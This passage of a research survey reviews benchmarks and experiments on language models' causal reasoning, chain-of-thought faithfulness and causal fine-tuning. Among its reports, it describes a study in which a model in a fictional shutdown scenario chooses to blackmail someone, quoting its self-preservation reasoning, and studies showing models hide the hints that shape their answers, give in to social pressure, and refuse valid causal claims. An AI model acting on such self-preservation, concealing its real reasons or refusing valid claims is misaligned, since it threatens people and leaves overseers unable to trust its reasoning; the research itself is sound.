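All twelve models recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but they differed much more in judging which conclusions it supported. Models that got nearly every answerable question right still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the scene contained an instrument. This is similar to GPT-5's most common error on the published studies, which was naming the wrong causal quantity. In both cases, a model can recognise the design but misjudge which group's average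 effect it reveals.

Every model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the interval was centred in the right place but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra came fourth overall on the hard exam because of its poor uncertainty estimates, despite having the highest pass rate.

Some differences in the table are less informative than they look. The realistic exam had only about 34 tasks marked right or wrong, so one task changes the pass rate by about three percentage points. Claude Fable 5.1's low pass rate on that exam includes tasks that its provider's safety filter blocked, and a blocked answer doesn't measure causal judgement. The researchers removed scenes that triggered the filter before they wrote the hard exam.

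CausalDS may also have shortcuts. Its program assembles graphs from a catalogue of standard patterns, so a model trained on enough scenes could learn to abstain whenever a story mentions an instrument and a hidden cause. The simple classifier that Clarke and colleagues recommend for CLadder would be a useful comparison here.

### Rung collapse and unjustified refusals

Pearl also describes his three levels of causal questions as the rungs of a ladder. Rung collapse means answering a question from a higher rung with evidence from a lower one. In the first hospital story, the recovery rate if everyone took the drug would be 0.45, and answering 0.65 would be an example of rung collapse.

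Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, measured rung collapse on 1,360 cases in which an association suggests a causal claim that is wrong. GPT-3.5 accepted 17.3% of these claims, GPT-5.2 accepted 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 1.5%. Since the right answer was always to reject the claim, the collapse rate is the error rate on these cases, and a model that rejected every causal claim would have a rate of zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had an advantage because the researchers had used it and GPT-4o to check the first cases they wrote, and had revised those that scored poorly.

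The full benchmark has 5,147 cases and includes valid claims, backed by evidence such as a randomised trial or a lottery, so it can also detect unjustified refusals. On a balanced set of 100 cases, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5.2 did almost equally well on the invalid claims, rejecting 96% and 100% of them, but Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted only 40% of the valid claims, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90%.

A model that correctly refuses to endorse a causal claim must also give the right reason. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. To get credit, a model has to identify this confounding, say what information would resolve it (such as whether golfers of similar skill were assigned brands at random), and decline to endorse the claim until it has that information. A model that says only that more research is needed gets no credit.

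Five models tested on 1,000 cases containing traps noticed the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in roughly half of all the cases they described the flaw and then failed to reflect it in their final answer. The size of this problem is uncertain because results vary greatly between sets of cases. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made this mistake in 49.5% of the 1,000 cases but accepted only 15.1% of the false claims in the rung-collapse test.

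Social pressure sharply reduced some models' accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 96.7% of 304 cases correctly at first, but 27.3% after a challenge to its answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 84.5%.

### Caution disappears when someone asks for advice

A model can become less careful even when nobody challenges its answer. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) wrote six business scenarios in which a correlation does not establish a cause, such as a 15% reduction in labour costs at firms that had adopted AI. Four models received two versions of each scenario, one asking for an academic examination of the data and the other for advice on a management decision. A response counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as confounding or reverse causation.

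| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | Advice, after a prompt to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100.0% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Okumura followed the advice with the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The models then raised the problems they had left out, so they must already have been able to recognise them.

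The comparison exaggerates the effect of context, though, because the academic request also told the models to consider causal relationships and the request for advice did not. The wording of the request for advice mattered too. Of the 35 cautious responses to requests for advice, 34 came from the one scenario that asked how the company should judge the matter. The other five scenarios asked for things like a proposal or an explanation for a management meeting, and only 1 of 200 responses to them was cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 marked all the responses, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of its marks and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were for Opus 4.7's own advice.

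Even so, the result exposes a gap in benchmarks like CausalDS, which offer abstention as a permitted answer. A manager asking for a proposal usually doesn't mention that option, so a model could score well on such a benchmark and still give the manager a confident plan based on a correlation.

### Scenarios with no reference answer

Some causal questions have no agreed answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions for the WhatIfBench benchmark, from sources including the web series *xkcd What If* and alternate-history forums. Of these, 113 concern science and technology, 79 concern history and society, and 28 combine the two.

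Models answer in ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 then breaks each answer into separate claims and draws a graph of the links between them, from which it produces two scores:

- The process score is the percentage of causal links in the graph that GPT-5.4, acting as a strict judge, finds clearly stated in the answer.
- The rubric score is the average mark, from 1 to 10, on criteria written for that question, converted to a percentage.

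The final score is the average of the two. Wang and colleagues tested six models and then repeated the marking with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. These are the results for the two best models:

| Model | Judge | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.6 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
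| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.9 | 54.9 | 58.9 |

The choice of judge seems to matter little, since changing it left the ranking of all six models the same. GPT-5.5 therefore did not win merely because a related model marked it. Human scores also correlated well with the automatic ones (0.81 for process and 0.88 for the rubric). However, the instructions that both judges followed matter a great deal.

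The process score measures how explicitly an answer states its causal links, not whether they are true, so a clearly worded but false chain of causes could get full marks. The judge is also instructed to reject links by default. Human auditors considered 89% to 92% of the extracted links valid, while GPT-5.4 accepted only 66% of those in GPT-5.5's answers. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from the strict standard rather than faulty reasoning. Style also affects the score. When GPT-5.5 used the CausalCoT prompt, its process score fell from 72.8 to 64.0 on science questions and rose from 57.4 to 68.3 on history and society, leaving its overall process score almost unchanged.

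The rubric score doesn't depend on reaching a single correct conclusion, but the rubric still acts as a partial answer key, which the models aren't given. One question reads only "What If Female US Combat Pilots in WWII?" The sample answer predicts a modest military benefit and a larger effect on women's rights after the war. It got 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it didn't explain what earlier change in American society would have made the policy possible. It also lost marks for not mentioning the Soviet Union's women pilots. The question didn't ask for these points, though a historian might want them, and the prompt told the model to answer directly.

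Wang and colleagues also ran their six models on CounterBench. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, compared with 50.3% in Clarke and colleagues' earlier test. The prompt or the answer format is the more likely cause of the earlier score, since the model is able to follow the causal rules. The two teams' scores for the same model differed by 33 points on a test with a definite answer key, while replacing the judge on WhatIfBench changed no model's final score by more than 1.6 points.

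## Testing whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer

To test whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer, researchers treat the model as the causal system, change part of what it has written and see whether its answer changes. Such an experiment can show how the model reached its answer, which the text alone cannot.

### Two routes from question to answer

The causal graph has three variables: the question, the chain of thought and the answer. The question affects the chain, and the chain may affect the answer. The question can also affect the answer directly, because the model can still read the question when it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) traces unfaithful reasoning to this direct route, which lets a model write a plausible chain that does not affect its answer.

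*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measures the two routes by adding a hint to a question and computing the natural direct and indirect effects, the same quantities as in CLadder's alarm-clock question. In this invented example, the hint favours answer B, and the table shows how often the model answers B:

| | Chain written without the hint | Chain written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
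| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Total effect = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

Natural direct effect = 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10

Natural indirect effect = 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

To measure the direct effect, researchers show the model the hint but keep the chain it wrote without the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they hide the hint but keep the chain the model wrote with it. The remaining 0.05 appears only when the hint and the chain written with it are both present. Researchers can run the same model on all four combinations of hint and chain, whereas a hospital cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

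Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned using a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Macar, Bogdan and colleagues showed in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a chain of thought can still carry the influence of a hint it never mentions. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening of that chain into a prompt without the hint, lengthening it by one sentence at a time, and had the model finish it 100 times from each point.

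The more of the chain the researchers pasted in, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. These results show that a hint can affect the answer indirectly, through the written reasoning. They don't show how much of a hint's average effect is indirect, because the researchers chose only chains that had ended in the hinted answer.

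### Valid steps and faithful steps

A chain of thought is valid if its steps are correct and lead to its conclusion. It is faithful if it reflects the information the model used to reach its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, recommends testing both because a chain can have either property without the other.

Suppose a question asks how many pencils remain after someone takes 4 from three boxes of 7. A model that remembers the answer might write "3 × 7 = 21, and 21 − 4 = 17" without using those steps to reach it, so its reasoning is valid but unfaithful. Another model might write "3 × 7 = 24", subtract 4 from that result and answer 20, which is faithful but invalid. A reader can check validity by following the arithmetic, but checking faithfulness requires an intervention.

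### Deleting, corrupting, replacing and resampling

There are four common ways to intervene on a step such as "3 × 7 = 21":

- Deletion removes the step and leaves the rest of the text alone.
- Corruption introduces a small error, such as changing 21 to 22.
- Replacement puts something else in its place, such as an unrelated fact or a sentence from another model.
- Resampling cuts the chain just before the step and has the model write a new continuation, usually many times.

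Lanham and colleagues introduced several of these tests in 2023. They removed steps from a model's written reasoning, inserted mistakes, and cut the reasoning short before asking for an answer. Nwadike and colleagues cite this work as evidence that answers can stay the same after substantial edits to the stated reasoning.

The result of such a test depends on whether the model has to answer immediately or can keep writing. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) let nine open models keep writing after altering their reasoning. They used problems that all nine models had solved, including 600 from mathematics olympiads, and intervened at one of five points in each chain of thought. Their seven interventions included inserting random characters, a Wikipedia paragraph or a false mathematical fact, and paraphrasing everything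 written so far. After most interventions, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of eight attempts on nearly every problem.

If a model's answer stays the same after a reasoning step is corrupted, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed and corrected the error. In this experiment, the length of the reasoning suggests correction. Some irrelevant or misleading insertions more than tripled the length of the chain, which would be odd if the models had ignored them. Paraphrasing the reasoning without changing its meaning shortened the chains and lowered accuracy. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "let me check", which seem to help models correct themselves.

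### The True-Thinking Score

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) prevent this kind of repair by making the model answer immediately. They treat each sentence as a step. To test a step, they cut the chain just after it, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability the model gives to the answer it reached with its full chain. They then compare the original step with a version that has each number shifted by up to 3. If a step contains no numbers, they delete it instead.

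They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

Necessity effect = P(answer | earlier steps intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps intact, step altered)

Sufficiency effect = P(answer | earlier steps altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier steps altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

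These are differences in the model's confidence, not the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that González and Nori estimated. The sufficiency effect matters when steps can substitute for one another. In a hypothetical example, altering a step lowers the model's confidence from 0.99 to 0.97 when the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.60 to 0.10 when they are not. A test of necessity alone would score the step 0.02, but the combined score is 0.26.

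Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning the two changes in confidence average at most half a percentage point. They tested eight large open models on MATH, the set of competition problems. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, reported the range as 30% to 60%. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people should be careful when reviewing chains of thought because "they may not be linked to the final output".

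They also tested smaller models and used other sets of mathematics problems and a common-sense test. High scores were rare. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average score of about 0.03 on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3.

Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some looked like self-correction. In one problem, the model has to find the side of a regular octagon made by cutting the corners off a 10-inch square. It reaches 4.14 inches, writes "Wait, but let me compute" and repeats the last subtraction with more decimal places. Every sentence of this check scored below 0.005.

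Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when it was prompted again with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed, but its accuracy fell quickly when high-scoring steps were removed. Copying may explain part of this result, since the model can read off the final result if the shortened chain still contains it. Training provides better evidence, because a trained model has to write a new chain for each problem. After training on 300 shortened chains, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still scored 88% on MATH, while its average output fell by a third, from 732 to 488 tokens. The paper's text gives the reduction as 66%, which is actually the share that remained.

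Zhao and colleagues also found a pattern in the models' internal activations that matches the score. They averaged a model's activations on high-scoring steps and subtracted the average for steps with a score of zero. They then added this difference to the activations for correct self-checks that the model had ignored. In the best case, this raised the share of right answers from zero to about 51%. They also tested whether such a difference could make a model use or ignore a step. A difference based on the full score changed 38.0% and 62.5% of answers, compared with 10.0% and 41.6% for one based on necessity alone.

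### What a low score can mean

A step can score low even if a different result from it could have changed the answer. When someone adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets the same total, the second sum changes nothing, but it would have mattered if the totals had differed. The octagon check may be like this. Its necessity effect was bound to be small because 4.14 already appeared in the text.

The sufficiency effect is designed to detect such backup steps by measuring whether a correct check can still lead to the right answer when the earlier numbers are wrong. Many checks failed this test too, which is stronger evidence that the models were not using them. But the test makes a model answer immediately after a passage in which most of the numbers conflict with the check. If the model could keep writing, it might resolve the conflict, as the models in von Recum and colleagues' experiment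 often did.

The score can also miss steps that matter later. If a model misreads a number in the third line of a 30-line calculation, every later line may be wrong. But after three lines the model may have almost no confidence in any answer, so altering the number has little effect and the step looks decorative. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that later steps scored higher on average. They acknowledge that the method may not capture every causal path. The 30% to 60% range therefore measures how many steps had little immediate effect, some of which may have been useful.

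Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, also found that much of a typical chain is unnecessary. They tracked the probability of the final answer after each step. Models often settled on an answer in a single step, well before the end of the chain, and the remaining steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened chains by up to 55% with negligible loss of accuracy.

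*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tries to rule out the possibility that steps look unnecessary only because they back each other up, but its argument reverses an inequality. When GPT-5.4 judged whether a text was positive or negative, removing a step changed its answer only 0.1% of the time. The paper argues that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, at most 1/k of its steps can be necessary, so GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes, which the paper treats as absurd. But if 0.001 ≤ 1/k, then k is at most 1,000, and could be two. Two complete routes would be enough to make every step unnecessary, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

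Zhao and colleagues' sufficiency effect handles redundancy better. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) also defines sufficiency and necessity for reasoning steps. Zhao and colleagues object that its sufficiency measure leaves the earlier steps unchanged, so in practice it tests only necessity.

### Edits the model would not have written

Changing numbers or inserting sentences in a model's reasoning can produce text that the model would never write, and its reaction to such text may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Macar and colleagues tested this with a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from other models or from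 a different run of the same model. They also had the model generate its own sentences at the same point in its reasoning, and kept those with the intended meaning.

The borrowed and handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An experimenter who tried only handwritten sentences could have wrongly concluded that the chain of thought did not affect the model's behavior.

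Deleting a sentence to test its effect can also fail because the model may repeat the idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the chain. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect. The model's stated motive of self-preservation therefore seems to have been mostly a rationalisation.

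The larger effect of the planning sentences needs more caution because the measure uses only runs in which the idea never returned. In a run that never mentions a blackmail plan, the model may already have been likely to make a different decision. CLadder's talent and effort question involves the same selection problem. Comparing single replacements at one fixed point avoids this but does not stop the idea from returning.

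### When the content of a chain has to matter

Most of Zhao and colleagues' results come from problems that current models find fairly easy. A chain should matter more when a task needs many steps in sequence. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can complete a long serial calculation only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a version of this for transformers, the design behind most LLMs. On the most serial tasks, replacing the chain with something unrelated lowers accuracy to the level the model could reach without reasoning, however it was trained.

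A model's written reasoning can carry information for the model without meaning what it appears to mean in English. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that people should not read chains of thought as a record of thinking. Their main evidence comes from transformers they trained to find paths through mazes. The training examples included the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether the steps a model produced were valid.

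Models trained to solve mazes using correct written reasoning sometimes found the right path after invalid reasoning. Other models, trained on reasoning that belonged to different mazes, did about as well, and accuracy dropped only when the training set mixed correct and mismatched reasoning. Reasoning about another maze cannot help with the current one, so the models trained on it must have found the path some other way. Further training that rewarded correct paths raised accuracy but did not necessarily make the reasoning more valid.

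This is strong evidence that useful chains need not be valid, but it comes from small models trained on a narrow task. It does not show that a chain's content is irrelevant in large models, and Macar and colleagues found that changing a sentence's meaning can change a large model's decision. Kambhampati and colleagues partly allow for this, because they object to treating chains as explanations for users, not to studying how the text helps the model. They also report an experiment in which showing people a chain of thought, or a summary of one, made them more likely to accept a wrong answer. They recommend checking the solution itself.

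Nwadike and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. They define reasoning as a search in which intermediate results determine both the next step and when to stop. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial model's internal activations, so written steps are often the only part of the search they can examine. Nwadike and colleagues think researchers should measure faithfulness and try to improve it. This requires access to the text, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of the original chains, so outside experimenters cannot delete steps from the originals.

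### Whether reasoning requires exact rules

Lawrence and Maasch (2025) argue in *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies* that no score for final answers can establish that a model reasons, because reasoning is a process. They define reasoning as the repeated application of rules to existing beliefs and new evidence. A step is valid if it results from applying a rule exactly, and sound if the rule and everything else it relies on are also true. They call a system a "reasoning zombie" if it produces text that resembles reasoning without carrying out this process.

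Lawrence and Maasch gave their July 2026 conference talk, *What is AI reasoning?*, a new subtitle, "Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process". They argue that a system can learn its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. It can even choose at random which rule to apply next, but it has to execute the chosen rule exactly every time. They also ask researchers to define the type of reasoning they are studying before measuring it, which would have made some of the disputes over CLadder easier to settle.

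Under Lawrence and Maasch's definition of validity, a program that always answers "yes" when the second number is larger reasons validly because it applies its rule exactly, even when a confounder makes the rule wrong. Only the requirement of soundness excludes it. Whether a model reasons validly also depends on which rules are considered relevant. An LLM computes the probability of its next token by exact mathematical operations, but it may apply the rules of arithmetic only most of the time. Lawrence and Maasch leave researchers to specify the relevant rules for each task, so two researchers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

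### Correct answers can hide invalid reasoning

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accept bad reasoning when it ends in a correct answer, which is a problem for using them to judge whether long chains are valid. The researchers took mathematics problems with correct solutions and introduced one of four flaws without changing the final answer: they removed a necessary fact from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had an LLM write a circular argument. Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as detecting the flaw.

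All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also graded solutions well when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. But o1 detected only 25.2% of the flawed solutions with correct answers, GPT-5 detected 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%. People recruited online solved 80.8% of the problems they attempted and detected 74.5% of the flaws.

The comparison between people and models is imperfect. People graded only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones, on which they did worse. People were also stricter overall, marking down about 17% of the flawless solutions, whereas no model marked down more than 9.5%. Some of the flaws are also debatable. In one problem, Jeff has twice as many cars as trucks and 60 vehicles in total. The solution gives the right answer, 20 trucks, but surrounds it with invented principles instead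 of deriving it. GPT-6 Astra overlooked the missing derivation and gave the solution full marks, though the solution does check the answer by stating that 20 and its double make 60.

Sun and colleagues then intervened on the answer. In four open models, they took solutions that a model had wrongly accepted and replaced the internal activations for the correct answer with those for an answer one higher. This reversed 52.2% to 85.6% of the verdicts, depending on the model. It shows that the answer affects the verdict, but a good grader should also reject a solution whose answer is wrong. The models' written evaluations are more informative. In some, the model solved the problem itself and checked only that the answers matched, and in others it noticed something odd in the reasoning and invented a justification for it. If a program can check each step, as a proof checker does, the final answer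 cannot sway the grade in this way.

### Whether reliable answers are enough

Many people who build or use these models care more about results than about how the models reach them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave the magazine the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures using statistical associations that nobody fully understands. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further, arguing that some reasoning can consist purely of imitating the principles of reasoning, although it concedes that such reasoning remains brittle.

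Lawrence and Maasch accept that an imitation is sometimes good enough, but they object that tests cover a limited range of cases and that high scores are least informative about rare events, deliberate attacks and conditions unlike those of the test. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of doing so (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way. More CLadder questions, for example, would not expose a model that only compares two numbers.

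The conditions therefore have to vary in ways that would make known shortcuts fail, for example by changing when the nurses took the temperatures. If a model kept answering correctly through many such changes, that would be good evidence of reliability, whatever its chain of thought looked like. Inspecting chains of thought also has limited coverage, since a model that used its written steps on 1,000 problems may ignore them on the next.

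Judging a model by its past answers also requires someone to know which were right. Mathematicians can check a proof and biologists can measure a protein, but a doctor can never find out whether a particular patient would have survived without a drug. A model cannot build up a record of correct answers to questions like that, so the doctor has to judge its causal assumptions and the steps that follow from them.

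## Training models on causal problems and letting them experiment

One way to help a model that fails on causal questions is to train it on more of them. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, nearly always raises scores on questions that resemble the examples. But the model may have learned only the habits of the person or program that wrote them, so each gain needs to be checked on tests made by other people.

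### Rewarding pairs of answers

In *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback*, Hüyük, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Phi-3 Mini on pairs of questions about the same situation. In their first puzzle, which is similar to the later Candy Party, Anna is happy with at least 4 candies and Bill with at least 6. Dave is happy if Anna and Bill both are, or if he gets at least 10. The factual question lists everyone's candies and asks whether Dave is happy. The counterfactual question asks whether Dave would be happy if Anna's mood were reversed, regardless of how many candies she has.

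Suppose Anna gets 5 candies, Bill 7 and Dave 3. Dave is happy, but he would be unhappy if Anna were unhappy, so her happiness is necessary for his. To work this out, a model must correctly answer both the factual question and the counterfactual one for the same set of candies.

The researchers compared three kinds of training:

- Supervised training shows the model a correct written answer to each question.
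- Preference training has the model write several answers, then makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.
- Causal consistency feedback asks both questions in one dialogue and ranks the pairs of answers.

The ranking gives each pair of answers up to four points for correctly classifying the case on necessity, sufficiency and two mirror-image relations. By the paper's definitions, a pair gets four points if both the factual and counterfactual answers are right, three if only the factual answer is right, and two if the factual answer is wrong, whether or not the counterfactual one is right.

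In the puzzle, training on only factual or only counterfactual questions reduced errors on that type of question but did not make the model more consistent about sufficiency. Consistency feedback improved all three measures.

Hüyük and colleagues then used three more realistic problems, about breast cancer treatment, faults on power lines and a school maths question. They also tested on cause-effect pairs left out of training. The table gives the average error rate as a multiple of the untrained model's, so a figure above 1 means that training raised the error rate.

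| Pair tested | Supervised | Preference | Consistency feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair used in training | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| A new cause of the same effect | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| A→C, after training on A→B and B→C | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| B→C, after training on A→B and A→C | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| A→B, after training on A→C and B→C | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| A new effect of the same cause | 1.17 | 1.62 | 2.04 |

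Training roughly halved the errors on the original pair, and much of the gain remained when the model had to join two links into a chain. The gain for a new cause is less impressive than it looks, because the factual question stays the same and supervised training on factual questions alone had already cut the errors in that case to 0.60.

Consistency feedback doubled the errors when the effect was new. After this feedback, the model got 76.5% of yes-or-no answers wrong on the cancer problem, much worse than guessing. It may have kept answering about the treatment it learned about in training.

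The model also struggled with a version of the puzzle where A affects C both directly and through B. Examples of A's effects on B and on C do not show how much of A's effect on C passes through B, so they helped the model little with the link from B to C.

Each of these tests used the same scenario as the training, so they show that a model can reuse what it has learned about one set of guests or patients, but not that it could handle a different scenario.

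### Training on thousands of generated problems

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (Chen, Chen and Lu, 2026) uses far more varied problems. A program draws a random graph of ten variables, gives the variables sensible names, mismatched names or random four-letter strings, and generates probabilities from a structural causal model. It then writes questions about seven quantities, including the average treatment effect, the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) and the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. The language model must answer with both a yes or no and a number to four decimal places.

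They started with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gave it a short round of supervised training as a warm-up, and then compared five methods. The best was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and training favours those that score above the group's average. GRPO needs only the final answers, not worked solutions. These are some of the scores on CaLM, an existing set of causal questions:

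| Model | Average treatment effect | ETT | Probability of necessity | All seven quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, untrained | 59.4% | 21.0% | 1.4% | 27.2% |
| After the warm-up | 63.4% | 15.6% | 78.8% | 51.0% |
| After supervised training | 85.2% | 47.0% | 85.8% | 70.2% |
| After GRPO | 99.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 55.4% |

The simplest CLadder shortcut is to notice which of two probabilities is larger. This does not produce a numerical answer with four correct decimals, so the trained model must be choosing formulas and calculating.

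However, some of the gain probably comes from learning the test's conventions. In the paper's example of an ETT question, the chance of "appearance being high" is 0.4358 when traffic congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, for cases with low congestion, high congestion would have made high appearance more likely. Nothing confounds the two variables, so high congestion would have made it much less likely. But the answer key gives "Yes" and 0.3847, because it subtracts the high-congestion probability from the low-congestion one instead of the reverse.

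A model that reasoned correctly would get this question wrong. If the other ETT questions follow the same convention, that would explain why none of the five larger models in the comparison scored above 32% on them. Accuracy on the probability of necessity also jumped from 1.4% to 78.8% after only a warm-up, which looks more like learning the form of answer the test expects than learning causal inference.

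Chen and colleagues made five altered versions of CaLM to check for superficial learning. One keeps only questions that require adjusting for a confounder. The GRPO model scored 86.5% on it, compared with 40.7% for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, which is good evidence that the trained model adjusts for confounders. Another version removes the sentence that names the quantity. The two reinforcement-learning methods averaged 89.6% on that version, while supervised training fell to 39.5%.

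A third version deletes two necessary facts, so the right response is to report that information is missing. The GRPO model did so 86.5% of the time. But if every question in the set lacks information, as the description implies, a model that always gave that response would score 100%.

All five versions come from CaLM, and the training program copies CaLM's way of building questions. The only tests from elsewhere are three sets of mathematics problems, on which the average score rose from 72.7% to 72.9%, so the training did not harm the model's mathematics. The paper does not test the model on causal questions from any other source. The nearest evidence comes from Clarke and colleagues, whose models trained on CLadder also improved on CounterBench, though they still scored well below their CLadder results.

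### Replacing names with letters

Event names can mislead a model because pretraining ties them to familiar facts. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, remove the names before fine-tuning. GPT-4o-mini replaces each event in a question, such as "the husband sets the alarm", with a symbol, and a program then swaps the symbol for a randomly chosen capital letter. In causal terms, this is an intervention on the names. Random assignment removes any link between a name and the right answer, much as randomly assigning a drug removes the link between fever and treatment.

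Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on worked answers from CLadder and from PrOntoQA, a set of logic questions. They then tested it on the ordinary questions, versions with events swapped to contradict common sense, and versions with nonsense names.

| Training | PrOntoQA: ordinary / swapped / nonsense | CLadder: ordinary / swapped / nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples, original names | 99.5 / 70.8 / 79.0 | 68.0 / 68.9 / 62.7 |
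| 100 examples, letters | 87.5 / 82.5 / 81.0 | 76.0 / 78.0 / 69.4 |
| 90% of the data, original names | 100.0 / 74.0 / 83.8 | 95.4 / 95.7 / 88.1 |
| 90% of the data, letters | 99.5 / 93.0 / 96.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 / 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, the model scored 74% when events were swapped after ordinary training on nearly all the data, and 93% after training with letters. With only 100 examples, training with letters lowered its score on the ordinary questions by 12 points but still helped on the other two versions.

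The CLadder results are harder to interpret. Training on letters helped when examples were scarce but made little difference with the full data. It also leaves in place the patterns that Clarke and colleagues found in the numbers and wording, so a model could learn those just as easily. Gui and Ji also trained a model on only CLadder's yes-or-no answers, without worked reasoning, and it still reached 90.3% on the ordinary questions. Learned patterns could explain much of that score, and testing on the swapped and nonsense versions would not detect this because they come from the same generator as the ordinary questions.

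The paper claims that a 3B model trained on 100 examples outperforms larger ones, but GPT-4o with worked examples still scored higher on the nonsense questions, 74.4% to 69.4%. The small model's results also depend on GPT-4o-mini, which rewrites every test question.

Hiding the names is safe when a question states every causal relation, but not when the analyst needs the names to decide what to adjust for, as in the hospital example.

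### When a story contradicts stored knowledge

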